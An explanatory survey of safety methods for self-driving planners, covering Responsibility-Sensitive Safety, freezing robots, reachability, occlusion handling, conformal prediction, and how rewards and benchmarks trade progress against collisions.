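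A controller that acts on a prediction can start at once. If the prediction is that both cars will hold their speed, the controller can use the whole gap, but a wrong prediction may cause a collision. Designers have also tried assumptions between this and the worst case, such as that other drivers will brake and accelerate only within stated limits, behave dangerously for no more than a second or two, keep to actions typical of the manoeuvre they have begun, or make room. Each assumption allows more progress than the worst case but doesn't protect the vehicle from drivers who violate it.

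However cautiously a vehicle drives, other road users can still hit it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car with traffic on every side. The car cannot ensure that no other vehicle will hit it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Their alternative, which they developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It interprets the duty of care in tort law to mean that the ego vehicle must never cause an accident and must be careful enough to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. RSS starts from five rules: do not hit the car ahead, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing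 another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof of safety because road testing would take too long. They estimate that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and argue that society will expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

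For the first rule, let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or more, while the front car may brake at up to B. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. For two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², this gives 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. A two-second headway would be 40 m.

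The next table keeps the rear car's values and changes only the assumptions about the car ahead. The last column shows how many cars an hour could use the lane if each were 5 m long and kept the distance in that row.

| Assumption about the front car | Distance (m) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| It may stop instantly | 81.5 | 830 |
| It brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 56.5 | 1,170 |
| It brakes at up to 4 m/s² | 31.5 | 1,970 |
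| It holds its speed | 1.5 | 11,080 |

At a two-second headway, the lane carries 1,600 cars an hour, but the rear car is safe only if the front car brakes at no more than 4.8 m/s². The required gap also depends on the rear car's own braking and response time. It falls from 56.5 m to 30.6 m if the rear car can count on braking at 7 m/s² instead of 4, or to 34.1 m with the original brakes and a response time of 0.3 s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect self-driving cars to respond faster and brake better than human drivers, and they allow different values for wet or icy roads.

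A situation is dangerous when the distance between the cars is less than d. From that moment, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a for the response time, and must then brake at b or more until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. The distance must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and at that moment it is still just long enough for the required response to prevent one. The situation therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one.

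The vehicle calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and obeys the strictest. The limits cannot contradict each other, because none of them requires the vehicle to speed up. If the vehicle also had to accelerate when a car approached fast from behind, it could be required to speed up and to brake for the car ahead at the same time.

### When other drivers fill the gap

A gap of 56.5 m encourages other drivers to move into it. If a car 5 m long enters the middle of the gap at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle is only 25.75 m behind it. Under the single-lane rule, the ego vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² after its response time, and it slows to about 15 m/s before the distance is safe again. To return to 20 m/s, it must then widen the gap to 56.5 m.

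In total, the ego vehicle falls back by about 31 m, which delays it by 1.5 s. If this happens every 30 s, its average speed drops from 20 to 19 m/s. It still makes progress, but the repeated braking is unpleasant for its passengers and the drivers behind. The rule against reckless cutting-in may make the other driver responsible, but the ego vehicle still has to reopen the gap.

Changing lanes is harder, because a vehicle that must have 56.5 m both in front of it and behind it needs a gap of 118 m, or almost 6 s of traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust. They consider it over-cautious because such a car would block traffic. But when everyone is moving at the same speed, that rule would allow a far shorter gap than 118 m, so RSS can also be over-cautious if the designer chooses cautious parameters.

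### Objections and replies

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. This may happen if its brakes are better than expected, or if it hits something and stops almost instantly. After such a crash, the ego vehicle needs 81.5 m to stop but has only 56.5 m, and it could hit the wreck at 14 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a larger B covers more cases, but with an unlimited B the ego vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values.

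How much a vehicle should give up is partly a political choice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that RSS separates acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and that the boundary depends on what a particular society accepts. It also objects that RSS states its rules in terms of dynamics rather than formal logic, which prevents anyone from deriving their logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly addresses this objection by using the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the absence of collisions in the longitudinal direction. It also translates the verified model into Python code for simulation while preserving the proof.

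Zero accidents can be promised only if every road user follows the rules. For one compliant car among ordinary drivers, the promise is only that the car will not cause an accident. Other planners make a similar distinction. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes work by Althoff and colleagues that computes where other road users could go but leaves out behaviour for which they alone would be to blame. This distinction does not help a pedestrian who gets hit, so the rule that a car must avoid accidents when it can has to protect people who make serious mistakes.

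*Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to systems that assist human drivers, and its title describes a method for eliminating accidents without reducing traffic throughput. With the values used here, throughput would be about a quarter lower than with a two-second headway, so avoiding that loss would require faster responses, harder braking or a smaller B.

### The freezing robot problem

RSS assumes limits on what others may do at each moment. Many planners instead predict where each road user will be several seconds ahead and avoid those places. The prediction becomes less certain with time because small unknown accelerations add up and no new measurements correct them. Suppose two pedestrians' sideways speeds are each uncertain by 0.5 m/s (one standard deviation) and the planner allows for two standard deviations. The area it avoids around each pedestrian then widens by 1 m every second on each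 side, so the two areas fill a 3 m gap between the pedestrians after 1.5 s.

In 2010, Trautman and Krause described a consequence of unpredictability called the freezing robot problem. In a dense enough crowd, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. In traffic, driverless cars have stopped and blocked roads.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that growing uncertainty is not the main reason robots freeze in dense crowds. Even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly would freeze if people walked towards it shoulder to shoulder, because their paths would leave no gap. People get through such crowds because others move aside. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) accepts this argument and concludes that the planner needs to model how people and robots jointly avoid each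 other.

Trautman's planner predicts the paths of the robot and the pedestrians jointly, so that the predicted paths bend around one another. It also allows for several possible destinations for each person. He tested it in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in a 488-run study. At densities near one person per square metre, it performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot whose planner did not account for people making room swerved so far to avoid them that it hit a wall.

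*Frozone* (2020) describes a robot that identifies the pedestrians likely to trap it and steers away from the area where this would happen, without relying on their cooperation. The method is meant only to reduce freezing, at densities of up to one person per square metre. The paper notes that avoiding freezing completely is difficult in denser crowds unless people cooperate.

### A driver who does not yield

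A robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² stops within half a metre, so it can wrongly predict that someone will step aside and still stop in time. A car has less room for error. Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes 15 m ahead of a car that is 5 m/s faster. If the other driver reacts after 1 s and brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by 11.25 m before the speeds match, which leaves 3.75 m.

If the other driver does nothing, the ego vehicle can still escape by accelerating at 2 m/s², as long as the lane ahead is clear. It needs 6.25 m of the gap to match speeds, so it can wait up to 1.75 s for a sign that the driver is yielding. After that, only the other driver can prevent the collision. A careful planner can therefore choose which gap to try on the assumption that the other driver will cooperate, but it must keep an escape that works if the driver does not. In the merge tests described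 earlier, planners that relied on the other car's response sometimes collided with it when it did not yield.

### An oncoming car that is hostile for a limited time

*Back to the Future* (Anthony, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) expresses the amount of trust in the other driver as a single number, the reaction time. On a simulated two-lane street, the ego vehicle is heading for the end of its lane while a car approaches in the other. Until the reaction time has passed, the oncoming driver tries to hit the ego vehicle or force it off the road. After that, the driver tries to help, and the ego vehicle's planner chooses the actions of both cars. A reaction time of zero means complete cooperation, and one as long as the encounter is the worst case.

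With a reaction time of 1 s, the ego vehicle swerved and avoided the collision. With 2 s, the paper reports that the collision was unavoidable. Each result comes from a single simulated example, and the method improves a plan step by step from a starting guess, so it could miss a way to escape. Assuming a period of help is also optimistic, because a real driver who has just noticed the danger may not choose the best action for the ego vehicle.

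The study also addresses a weakness in the reach-avoid value function, which ignores collisions after the vehicle reaches its goal. A simpler version of the planner lets the vehicle drift from then on. The improved version is time-consistent, which means that the rest of the plan remains optimal when re-evaluated from a later moment. In a separate test, a single vehicle had to reach a goal among fixed obstacles from 100 random starting states. With the simpler planner, it reached the goal safely in 93 cases but stayed safe afterwards in only 63. With the time-consistent planner, it reached the goal safely in 88 and stayed safe afterwards in 78.

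The amount of computation grows only with the cube of the number of players and of the state's dimension, far more slowly than on a grid. Anthony and colleagues also used the method for a junction with two cars and a pedestrian, all of whom reached their goals without a collision. The solution is only locally optimal, so the method reduces computation but doesn't guarantee the best solution overall.

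### Reachability with a prediction

Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, kept the worst-case calculation but restricted what the other car could do. They took accelerations and turning rates from trajectories that a predictor produced for real traffic scenes, and grouped them into six driving modes, such as braking, turning left and going round a roundabout. For each mode, they computed the states from which the other car could force a collision using only that mode's actions. They also computed these states for a car that could do anything within its physical limits.

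These calculations take hours, so the vehicle stores the results as tables. On the road, it predicts the other car's trajectory, identifies the mode and looks up the current state. If the state is safe, the ordinary controller stays in control; otherwise an avoidance controller takes over. The vehicle uses a separate table in the same way to avoid kerbs.

The simulations used a T-junction and a roundabout, with three cases in each and 10 or 20 starting positions per case. In all, the cars came within 0.5 m of each other 32 times with no avoidance controller, once with avoidance but no prediction, and twice with both. The paper describes these as counts of trials in one place and of time steps in another. The table shows how far the ego vehicle strayed from its planned path.

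| Case | Average with prediction (m) | Average without (m) | Largest with prediction (m) | Largest without (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction 1 | 3.39 | 2.01 | 16.70 | 4.02 |
| T-junction 2 | 1.78 | 2.10 | 3.32 | 5.81 |
| T-junction 3 | 1.45 | 1.82 | 2.98 | 3.53 |
| Roundabout 1 | 2.32 | 2.81 | 3.96 | 4.60 |
| Roundabout 2 | 2.95 | 4.70 | 7.17 | 16.62 |
| Roundabout 3 | 1.90 | 2.36 | 4.33 | 5.05 |

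Prediction reduced the average deviation by 15 to 37% in five of the six cases. It also cut the time the vehicle spent avoiding the other car by 37% in the second roundabout case and 20% in the third junction case, but made no difference in the second junction case. In the first junction case, the avoidance controller pushed the vehicle towards a kerb. The kerb controller then took over and drove it further off course, until it could no longer follow its path.

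The test favoured prediction because the other car followed its predicted trajectory exactly, so the experiments measured the benefit of correct predictions but not the harm from wrong ones. The test was also slow, with the ego vehicle's target speed set at 2 m/s. For imperfect predictions, Li and colleagues multiply the probability of the predicted trajectory by the probability that it belongs to the chosen mode to get the probability of safety. If these were 95% and 90%, the guarantee would be only 85.5%.

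### Cars that the sensors cannot see

A driver hidden behind a parked lorry is even harder to predict, because the vehicle cannot detect whether there is one. A cautious planner assumes there is a car in every hidden place and avoids everywhere that car could go. At 15 m/s, a car covers 45 m in 3 s, so a vehicle planning 3 s ahead may have to treat the whole junction as blocked.

A self-driving vehicle doesn't need to avoid every place a hidden car might reach later, because it will see the car before they meet. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) treats the problem as a game in two stages. While the other car is hidden, the vehicle follows a fixed plan. Once it detects the car, it can respond to each of the car's movements. The plan is safe if, at every moment, the vehicle could still avoid a collision wherever a hidden car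 might be.

They compared this planner with the cautious one in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator:

- On a hill with a blind summit, the vehicle approached at 30 m/s. The new planner kept a higher speed than the cautious one while ensuring that it could stop for an obstacle just beyond the top.
- At a T-junction partly hidden by parked lorries, the cautious planner always froze. The new one slowed down to look. In one run, it saw the other car when it was 8 m from the junction and could still just stop, but it was safe to accelerate through. In another run, it stopped and let the car pass.
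- Behind a lorry travelling at 12 m/s, the cautious planner never overtook. The new one dropped back to improve its view, pulled out, and stayed ready to return until it knew that it could finish. When an oncoming car appeared earlier, it abandoned the attempt.

Here the vehicle gives up a little speed to gain information, which opens up routes that the cautious planner rejects. However, these were individual demonstrations with no collision rates, and the vehicle had perfect knowledge of everything in view. The theory also allows this less cautious treatment for only one hidden road user at a time, so the planner must avoid everywhere any others could reach.

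### Calibrated prediction sets

A planner can also measure how wrong its predictions tend to be. Conformal prediction sorts the errors from n past cases from smallest to largest, then draws a region around each new prediction that will contain the true outcome with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The region's radius is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 past cases and δ = 5%, this is the 95th smallest error. The method works with any predictor, but the new case must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them all would not change the probabilities.

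Interaction undermines this condition. Suppose the errors came from drives in which the ego vehicle merged boldly and other drivers braked. If the calculated radius makes the vehicle merge more cautiously, other drivers may not brake, and the old errors will no longer describe their behaviour. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies this problem for agents that predict and react to one another, and uses a separate radius for each future time step.

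*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) proposes updating the vehicle's policy in stages and using a robust form of conformal prediction that allows for the resulting change in other drivers' behaviour. For example, if the calibrated radius is 1.8 m and a policy update can shift another driver's path by at most 0.4 m, a radius of 2.2 m around the old prediction is still valid. But the designer must again make an assumption about other drivers, this time about the limit on how strongly they react.

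Both papers date from November 2025, and calibration under interaction remains an active research problem. The guarantees are also modest by the standards of road safety. At δ = 5%, the other driver may leave the region in one encounter out of 20, although most of these errors would not lead to a crash. Reducing that to one in a million would take about a million calibration cases, so the method faces much the same shortage of data that led Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to look for a proof.

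## What happens when progress and collisions are added into one reward?

A planner that uses conformal prediction is designed for a stated error rate, such as one encounter in 20. Training a policy by reward also allows some rate of collisions, which depends on the size of the reward for progress and the penalty for a crash, but the designer rarely states that rate.

In reinforcement learning, a policy drives in a simulator and receives a number, the reward, after each step. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the total. The simplest reward for driving is a weighted sum:

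reward = kilometres driven − C × collisions

Unlike the constraint in the trajectory planner's formula, a collision here only subtracts C points, and enough extra progress can make up for it.

### The weight as an exchange rate

Suppose a vehicle earns one point per kilometre and nothing for staying parked. It sets out 21 times on a 10 km route, arrives 19 times and crashes halfway twice. It has driven 200 km and had two collisions, which is one per 100 km. If the penalty for each collision, C, is 100 points, it has earned 200 points and lost 200, so it would have scored the same by staying parked.

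The length of the route doesn't affect whether driving scores higher than parking. A vehicle that averages K kilometres per collision earns an average of K − C points per collision, so driving and parking score the same when K equals C. If the vehicle crashes less often than that, driving scores higher.

The weight also determines smaller decisions, such as whether to merge into a risky gap. A vehicle that waits 10 s for the next gap loses 0.28 km at 28 m/s, or 0.28 points, from a drive of fixed duration. Taking the risky gap scores higher on average if it raises the chance of a crash by less than 0.28/C.

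| C | Driving and parking score the same at | Highest crash risk worth taking to save 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 km per collision | 1 in 36 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 km per collision | 1 in 3,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 km per collision | 1 in 3.6 million |

The figures in the last column apply only if the vehicle can drive on after a crash. If the crash ends the drive, the vehicle also loses the reward it would have collected later. With C = 10 and 50 km still to go, a crash then loses 60 points instead of 10, and the acceptable risk falls from 1 in 36 to 1 in 214. A small penalty can therefore produce fairly careful driving if the expected reward from the rest of the drive is large.

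Discounting, by contrast, makes the gamble on the entrance ramp look better than it is. Most algorithms count later rewards for less, and the vehicle gains progress from the first second, while any collision comes after several seconds. With a discount of 1% per step of 0.1 s, a penalty 5 s away counts for only 61% of its value.

### Rewards that scored a crash above staying parked

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates such exchange rates for published research. It reviews 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving and examines 10 of them closely, mostly through correspondence with their authors. Nine of the 10 gave enough information for the calculation.

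The first test compared a vehicle that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Under seven of the nine reward functions, the crash scored higher because the points for half a trip exceeded the collision penalty.

The second test looked for the exchange rate itself. Real rewards have many terms, so C is not visible in the formula. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the total reward G for three complete drives and solved for the probability of arrival p at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

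G(parked) = p·G(arrival) + (1 − p)·G(crash halfway)

The corresponding distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of the route. In the example above, p is 19/21, which gives (9.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 100 km.

Knox and colleagues compared the results with police-reported crash rates for American drivers. To estimate the rate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, they multiplied that age group's rate by 37, an estimate of how much a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more raises the risk. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would have scored driving above parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they say should not be held to real-world standards.

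The test measures what a reward would allow, and a trained policy may drive much better. Avoiding a collision still raises the score under all these rewards, often with almost no loss of progress. All eight research groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had also adjusted their reward weights by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. But those weights may suit only the roads and the algorithm on which the designer tuned them. When progress and safety conflict, the policy may then follow a trade-off set by the weights that the designer never checked.

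### Would a larger penalty stop the car from moving?

Raising C until it matches the risk that society accepts can keep a policy from learning to drive, because a policy crashes constantly at the start of training. If it manages only 1 km per collision and C is a million, every attempt to drive scores far worse than standing still, so the algorithm learns to stand still and never gathers the experience it would need to improve.

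Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a low collision penalty. Training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or the designer can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The final policy is then trained on the real trade-off between progress and collisions. Knox and colleagues also point out that no fixed low penalty solves the problem, because the penalty that discourages collisions without discouraging driving depends on how good the policy currently is.

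Designers need to choose the measure of progress as carefully as the collision penalty. A reward for each step of progress may lead a policy to drive in circles and collect the same points repeatedly. If the reward is instead the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would much prefer the second.

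Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the reward in money, so that no arbitrary weights are necessary. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometre were worth $1, a car that killed one person every 11.6 million km would score the same as a parked car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put human driving at about one fatal accident per million hours, which is 50 million km at an average of 50 km/h. On these figures, a car about four times as deadly as a human driver would still score higher by driving than by staying parked. Using money makes the trade-off between distance and deaths explicit, but people may still reject it.

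### Subgoals at an intersection

Later work has changed both the rewards and other parts of the system. *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Huang, 2025) divides the driving between two policies. Once a second, the upper policy chooses a subgoal from 12 points within 20 m along the vehicle's possible routes. The lower policy steers towards that point, so its goal moves every second.

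The lower policy receives +1 for reaching the subgoal, −1 for a collision, −1 for leaving the road and −0.05 for every 0.1 s step, with small additional rewards for getting closer and turning the right way. Two seconds of waiting therefore carry the same penalty as a collision. This weighting is poorly suited to intersections, where a careful driver may wait much longer.

The upper policy handles collisions with a constraint instead of a term in its reward. For each possible subgoal, a separate network predicts where the ego vehicle and the five nearest cars will be over the next second. If the predicted paths collide, a fixed rule gives that subgoal a probability of practically zero.

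Huang tested the method in simulation on left turns, right turns and crossings, with 50 traffic patterns for each. Three standard learning algorithms used the lower policy's reward, with the final destination in place of the subgoal.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 22.0% | 28.7% |
| PPO | 47.3% | 31.3% |
| SAC | 74.0% | 10.0% |
| Subgoals without collision prediction | 81.3% | 11.3% |
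| Subgoals with collision prediction | 94.7% | 3.3% |

Subgoals alone raised the completion rate but did not reduce collisions below SAC's level. Adding the collision predictor cut collisions from 17 to 5 in 150 runs and also raised the completion rate. Progress and safety can therefore improve together while a policy is still making avoidable mistakes. The relative weights of progress and collisions in the reward begin to matter once those mistakes are gone and improving one means worsening the other.

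The collision rate also depended on how the network predicted the other cars. When it assumed that they would hold their speed, the rate was 8.7%. When it predicted their movements but ignored how they might respond to the ego vehicle's subgoal, the rate was 4.7%, only two collisions more than the full method. The 1 s horizon is short compared with the 2.5 s that a car at 10 m/s needs to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so a subgoal can pass the check and still leave the vehicle unable to avoid a crash.

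### Twelve rewards compared

In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies with 12 rewards, using three training runs per reward, in the CARLA simulator among cars, pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. They tested each policy on 10 routes. The table shows eight of the 12 rewards.

| Reward | Reached the destination | Collisions per run | Speed at collision (km/h) |
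|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| Weighted sum of speed, collisions, lane position and steering | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 |
| Weighted sum of progress, arrival, overtaking, collisions and leaving the road | 0% | 0.67 | 7.1 |
| Smooth driving | 40% | 0.60 | 6.1 |
| Reward code written by a language model | 40% | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| Penalty for scenes that resemble a description of danger | 0% | 0.07 | 1.5 |
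| Comparison with fixed descriptions of safety and danger | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 |

The objection to large penalties predicts the failure in the first row. Progress earns no reward, so driving cannot make up for a collision, and the vehicle covered 1.5 m on average. The penalty for dangerous-looking scenes had much the same effect. With the weighted sum in the second row, the vehicle reached its destination in half the runs and collided in the other half, at the highest impact speed in the table.

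DriveVLM-RL gets part of its reward from vision-language models, which are neural networks that relate images to text. The first model compares a view from above with two sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a crash. When a detector finds a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal, a second model looks at several camera frames and describes the risk. Each answer takes 0.5 to 2 s, which is too slow for controlling a car, so the models only help to score the policy during training.

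The method then multiplies four factors instead of adding them. The factors score speed, lane position, heading and stability, each from 0 to 1. The risk assessment affects the speed factor, because a more dangerous scene lowers the speed at which that factor reaches 1. If three factors are 1 and the fourth is 0, their average is 0.75, but their product is 0. A policy therefore can't make up for a complete failure on one factor by doing well on the others. A collision still brings a separate large penalty.

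When Huang and colleagues trained a version without this product, using only the risk assessment, collisions fell to 0.10 per run. But the completion rate fell to 40%, and the average collision speed rose to 9.5 km/h. They found that the vehicle could score well by standing almost still. These results come from a single training run.

The full method's lead is less clear than it looks from the percentages. Its 57% is 17 of 30 runs, compared with 15 for the best weighted sum, and the comparison method with fixed descriptions had half as many collisions. Some of the methods also used different learning algorithms. The large difference is in impact speed, which suggests that the policy usually braked before a collision.

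That advantage lasted in four unfamiliar simulated towns, where its average impact speed was 4.9 km/h, less than half that of the two rewards tested alongside it. But it reached its destination in only 5.8% of runs there, compared with 14.3% for the smooth-driving reward. Huang and colleagues also retrained three policies with no penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The risk assessment helped but did not replace the penalty, since DriveVLM-RL still hit them 476 times during training, compared with 556 and 608 times for the other two policies.

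### Learning among copies of itself

In self-play, the same policy controls every vehicle in the simulation, so the traffic becomes more capable as the policy improves. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied this to driving with a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in under 10 days on one computer with eight graphics processors, without any recordings of human drivers.

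The reward was again a weighted sum of terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. But each simulated driver received its own random weights. The policy could observe its own weights but not those of other drivers, so it learned to drive cautiously or aggressively according to its weights, and to cope with both cautious and aggressive drivers around it. A designer can then adjust the trade-off between progress and collisions after training by changing the weights given to the policy as input.

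In simulated traffic, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. It also beat the best specialised planners on three outside benchmarks without training on any of them. In nuPlan, which uses scenes recorded on real roads, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. In Waymax, which uses recordings from Waymo's vehicles, it had 187 in 44,097. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who developed the policy, judged that none of the nuPlan collisions and only five of those in Waymax were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In about 42% of the Waymax collisions, the policy's vehicle already overlapped another road user, typically a pedestrian, when the scenario began. Neither the developers' fault assessment nor the simulated distance between incidents gives a crash rate for real roads.

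Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed the same approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to use the policy in a real car. A vehicle earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and the waypoints are about 5 s apart at the speed limit. With a limit of 50 km/h, that is 3.6 points per kilometre. At the highest collision weight they used, a vehicle loses 2.4 points for a collision at that speed. Ignoring the small terms for comfort and lane position, a vehicle that collides once every 660 m or so therefore scores the same as one that stays parked.

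This reward is extremely lenient by Knox and colleagues' test. Yet the better of the two policies collided in only 2.2% of the Waymax scenarios, compared with 0.4% for GIGAFLOW's policy. One reason for the low rate is that a collision ends the drive for any vehicle whose collision weight is at least half the maximum. If such a vehicle has eight waypoints left, it loses 4.4 points by crashing instead of 2.4.

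The random weights also show how much the exchange rate affects behaviour. Vehicles with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum made no further difference. About 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1, although only 19% of random pairs would include one. The other vehicle's weight made little difference, perhaps because a careful driver cannot always avoid a careless one.

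### What the sum leaves out

Some of the worst behaviour of the policies trained on the Tartu map came from how the reward measured driving, and changing the weights would not have corrected it. The penalty for running a red light applied when a vehicle crossed a line across its own lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations from tests in CARLA. In 16% of them, the vehicle had swerved into the oncoming lane, passed around the line and gone through the junction without a penalty. Most of the others arose because the test and the training simulator defined a violation differently.

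The reward had no term for giving way at a stop line, and the vehicles developed their own convention. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road. None ended in a collision, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one case. This convention is safe among copies of the same policy, but human drivers on either road would expect the side-road car to wait.

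At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of tests. When the pedestrian was already walking, the policy passed in front of them in 15% of tests and usually behind them in the rest.

More training may not solve this. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained self-play planners for 100 billion steps with two different rewards. The first covered only the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the second added comfort and lane position. The planners were tested among copies of themselves and among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a distance from the car ahead. The rate of at-fault collisions differed between the two kinds of traffic, and the gap was wider with the second reward. The paper credits GIGAFLOW's random reward weights with closing such gaps, but notes that the designer then has to search for a good range of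 weights instead of a good set.

### Collisions as a multiplier

Benchmarks for planners also combine progress and collisions into one number, and many multiply instead of adding. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded driving, scores a 4 s plan. Its original score is

(no at-fault collision) × (stays on the road) × (5·progress + 5·time to collision + 2·comfort)/12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The first factor is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user, so the plan's total score is 0 however much progress it made. In an ordinary weighted sum, a fast plan that led to such a collision could still get points for progress and comfort.

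The multiplier rules this out for a single plan, but not for an average over many. Suppose a bold plan makes full progress and scores 1 unless it collides, in which case it scores 0. If it collides with probability q, its average score is 1 − q. The table compares it with plans that never collide and get full marks for time to collision and comfort.

| Progress of the safe plan | Score | The bold plan scores higher if q is below |
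|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.96 | 4% |
| 60% | 0.83 | 17% |
| None | 0.58 | 42% |

A planner can therefore gain by accepting a 10% chance of a collision if the safe alternative covers only 60% of the distance. The time-to-collision term limits this, because a plan that comes too close to another vehicle loses up to 5/12 of its score even if it hits nothing. In nuPlan, a further multiplier sets the score to zero if the vehicle makes too little progress. Standing still then scores no more than crashing, so a planner whose only alternative is a dangerous manoeuvre cannot lower its score by trying it.

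CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. In the version that GIGAFLOW and its successors used, hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A planner that hits one car and completes the route therefore scores 60, while one that stops safely halfway scores 50. Of the two policies trained on the Tartu map, one completed 56% of CARLA's standard test routes and had a driving score of 30. The other completed 84% but scored 29 because it committed more infractions.

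Benchmarks also differ in how they weigh progress against safety. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan's score penalises hard braking but not running red lights, so running a light can raise a planner's score in nuPlan and lower it in CARLA. A planner trained on one of these scores learns the trade-offs that score rewards.

Short scenarios hide risk in two ways. First, a planner that collides in 1% of scenarios loses at most one point in 100 from its average score, but nuPlan and Waymax scenarios cover less than 100 m, so it collides at least once every 10 km. (The scenarios may be harder than ordinary driving, and other road users cause some of the collisions.) Second, a scenario can end before the danger affects the score. After 4 s, the vehicle on the entrance ramp needed 103 m to stop and had only 53 m left, but a 4 s test could have given it full marks because it had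 hit nothing and was still on the road.

### Planners that copy human drivers

An imitation-learned planner has no reward. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, trains a network to match human drivers' actions as closely as possible in the situations they met. The exchange rate C between progress and collisions is implicit in the recordings. Suppose drivers regularly wait 4 s rather than take a gap with a crash risk of 1 in 100,000. At 14 m/s, they give up 56 m of progress to avoid that risk, so they are driving as if C were at least 5,600 km per collision. A planner that copies them perfectly adopts their caution and any impatience in the data.

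Copying is never perfect, and the training does not weigh errors by their danger. An error of half a metre counts the same on an empty road as beside a parked lorry. Averaging different drivers' paths can also be harmful. If half the drivers pass an obstacle 3 m to the left of its centre and half pass 3 m to the right, the path with the smallest average squared error goes through the obstacle.

Small errors also add up. A planner that drifts towards the kerb reaches positions that human drivers rarely got into, so it has few examples of how to recover. Huang (2025) calls this covariate shift. Huang and colleagues (2026) add that a planner that imitates a demonstrator cannot surpass it and may learn the wrong cause for an action. For example, stationary cars in the recordings usually stay still for a while, so a planner may learn that being stationary is a reason not to move.

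Inverse reinforcement learning, which would learn the reward from the recordings, would make the hidden exchange rate between progress and collisions explicit. Knox and colleagues discuss this method but warn that nobody can check the learned reward without already knowing the right one. Their comparison of crashing and parking would at least reveal the worst errors.

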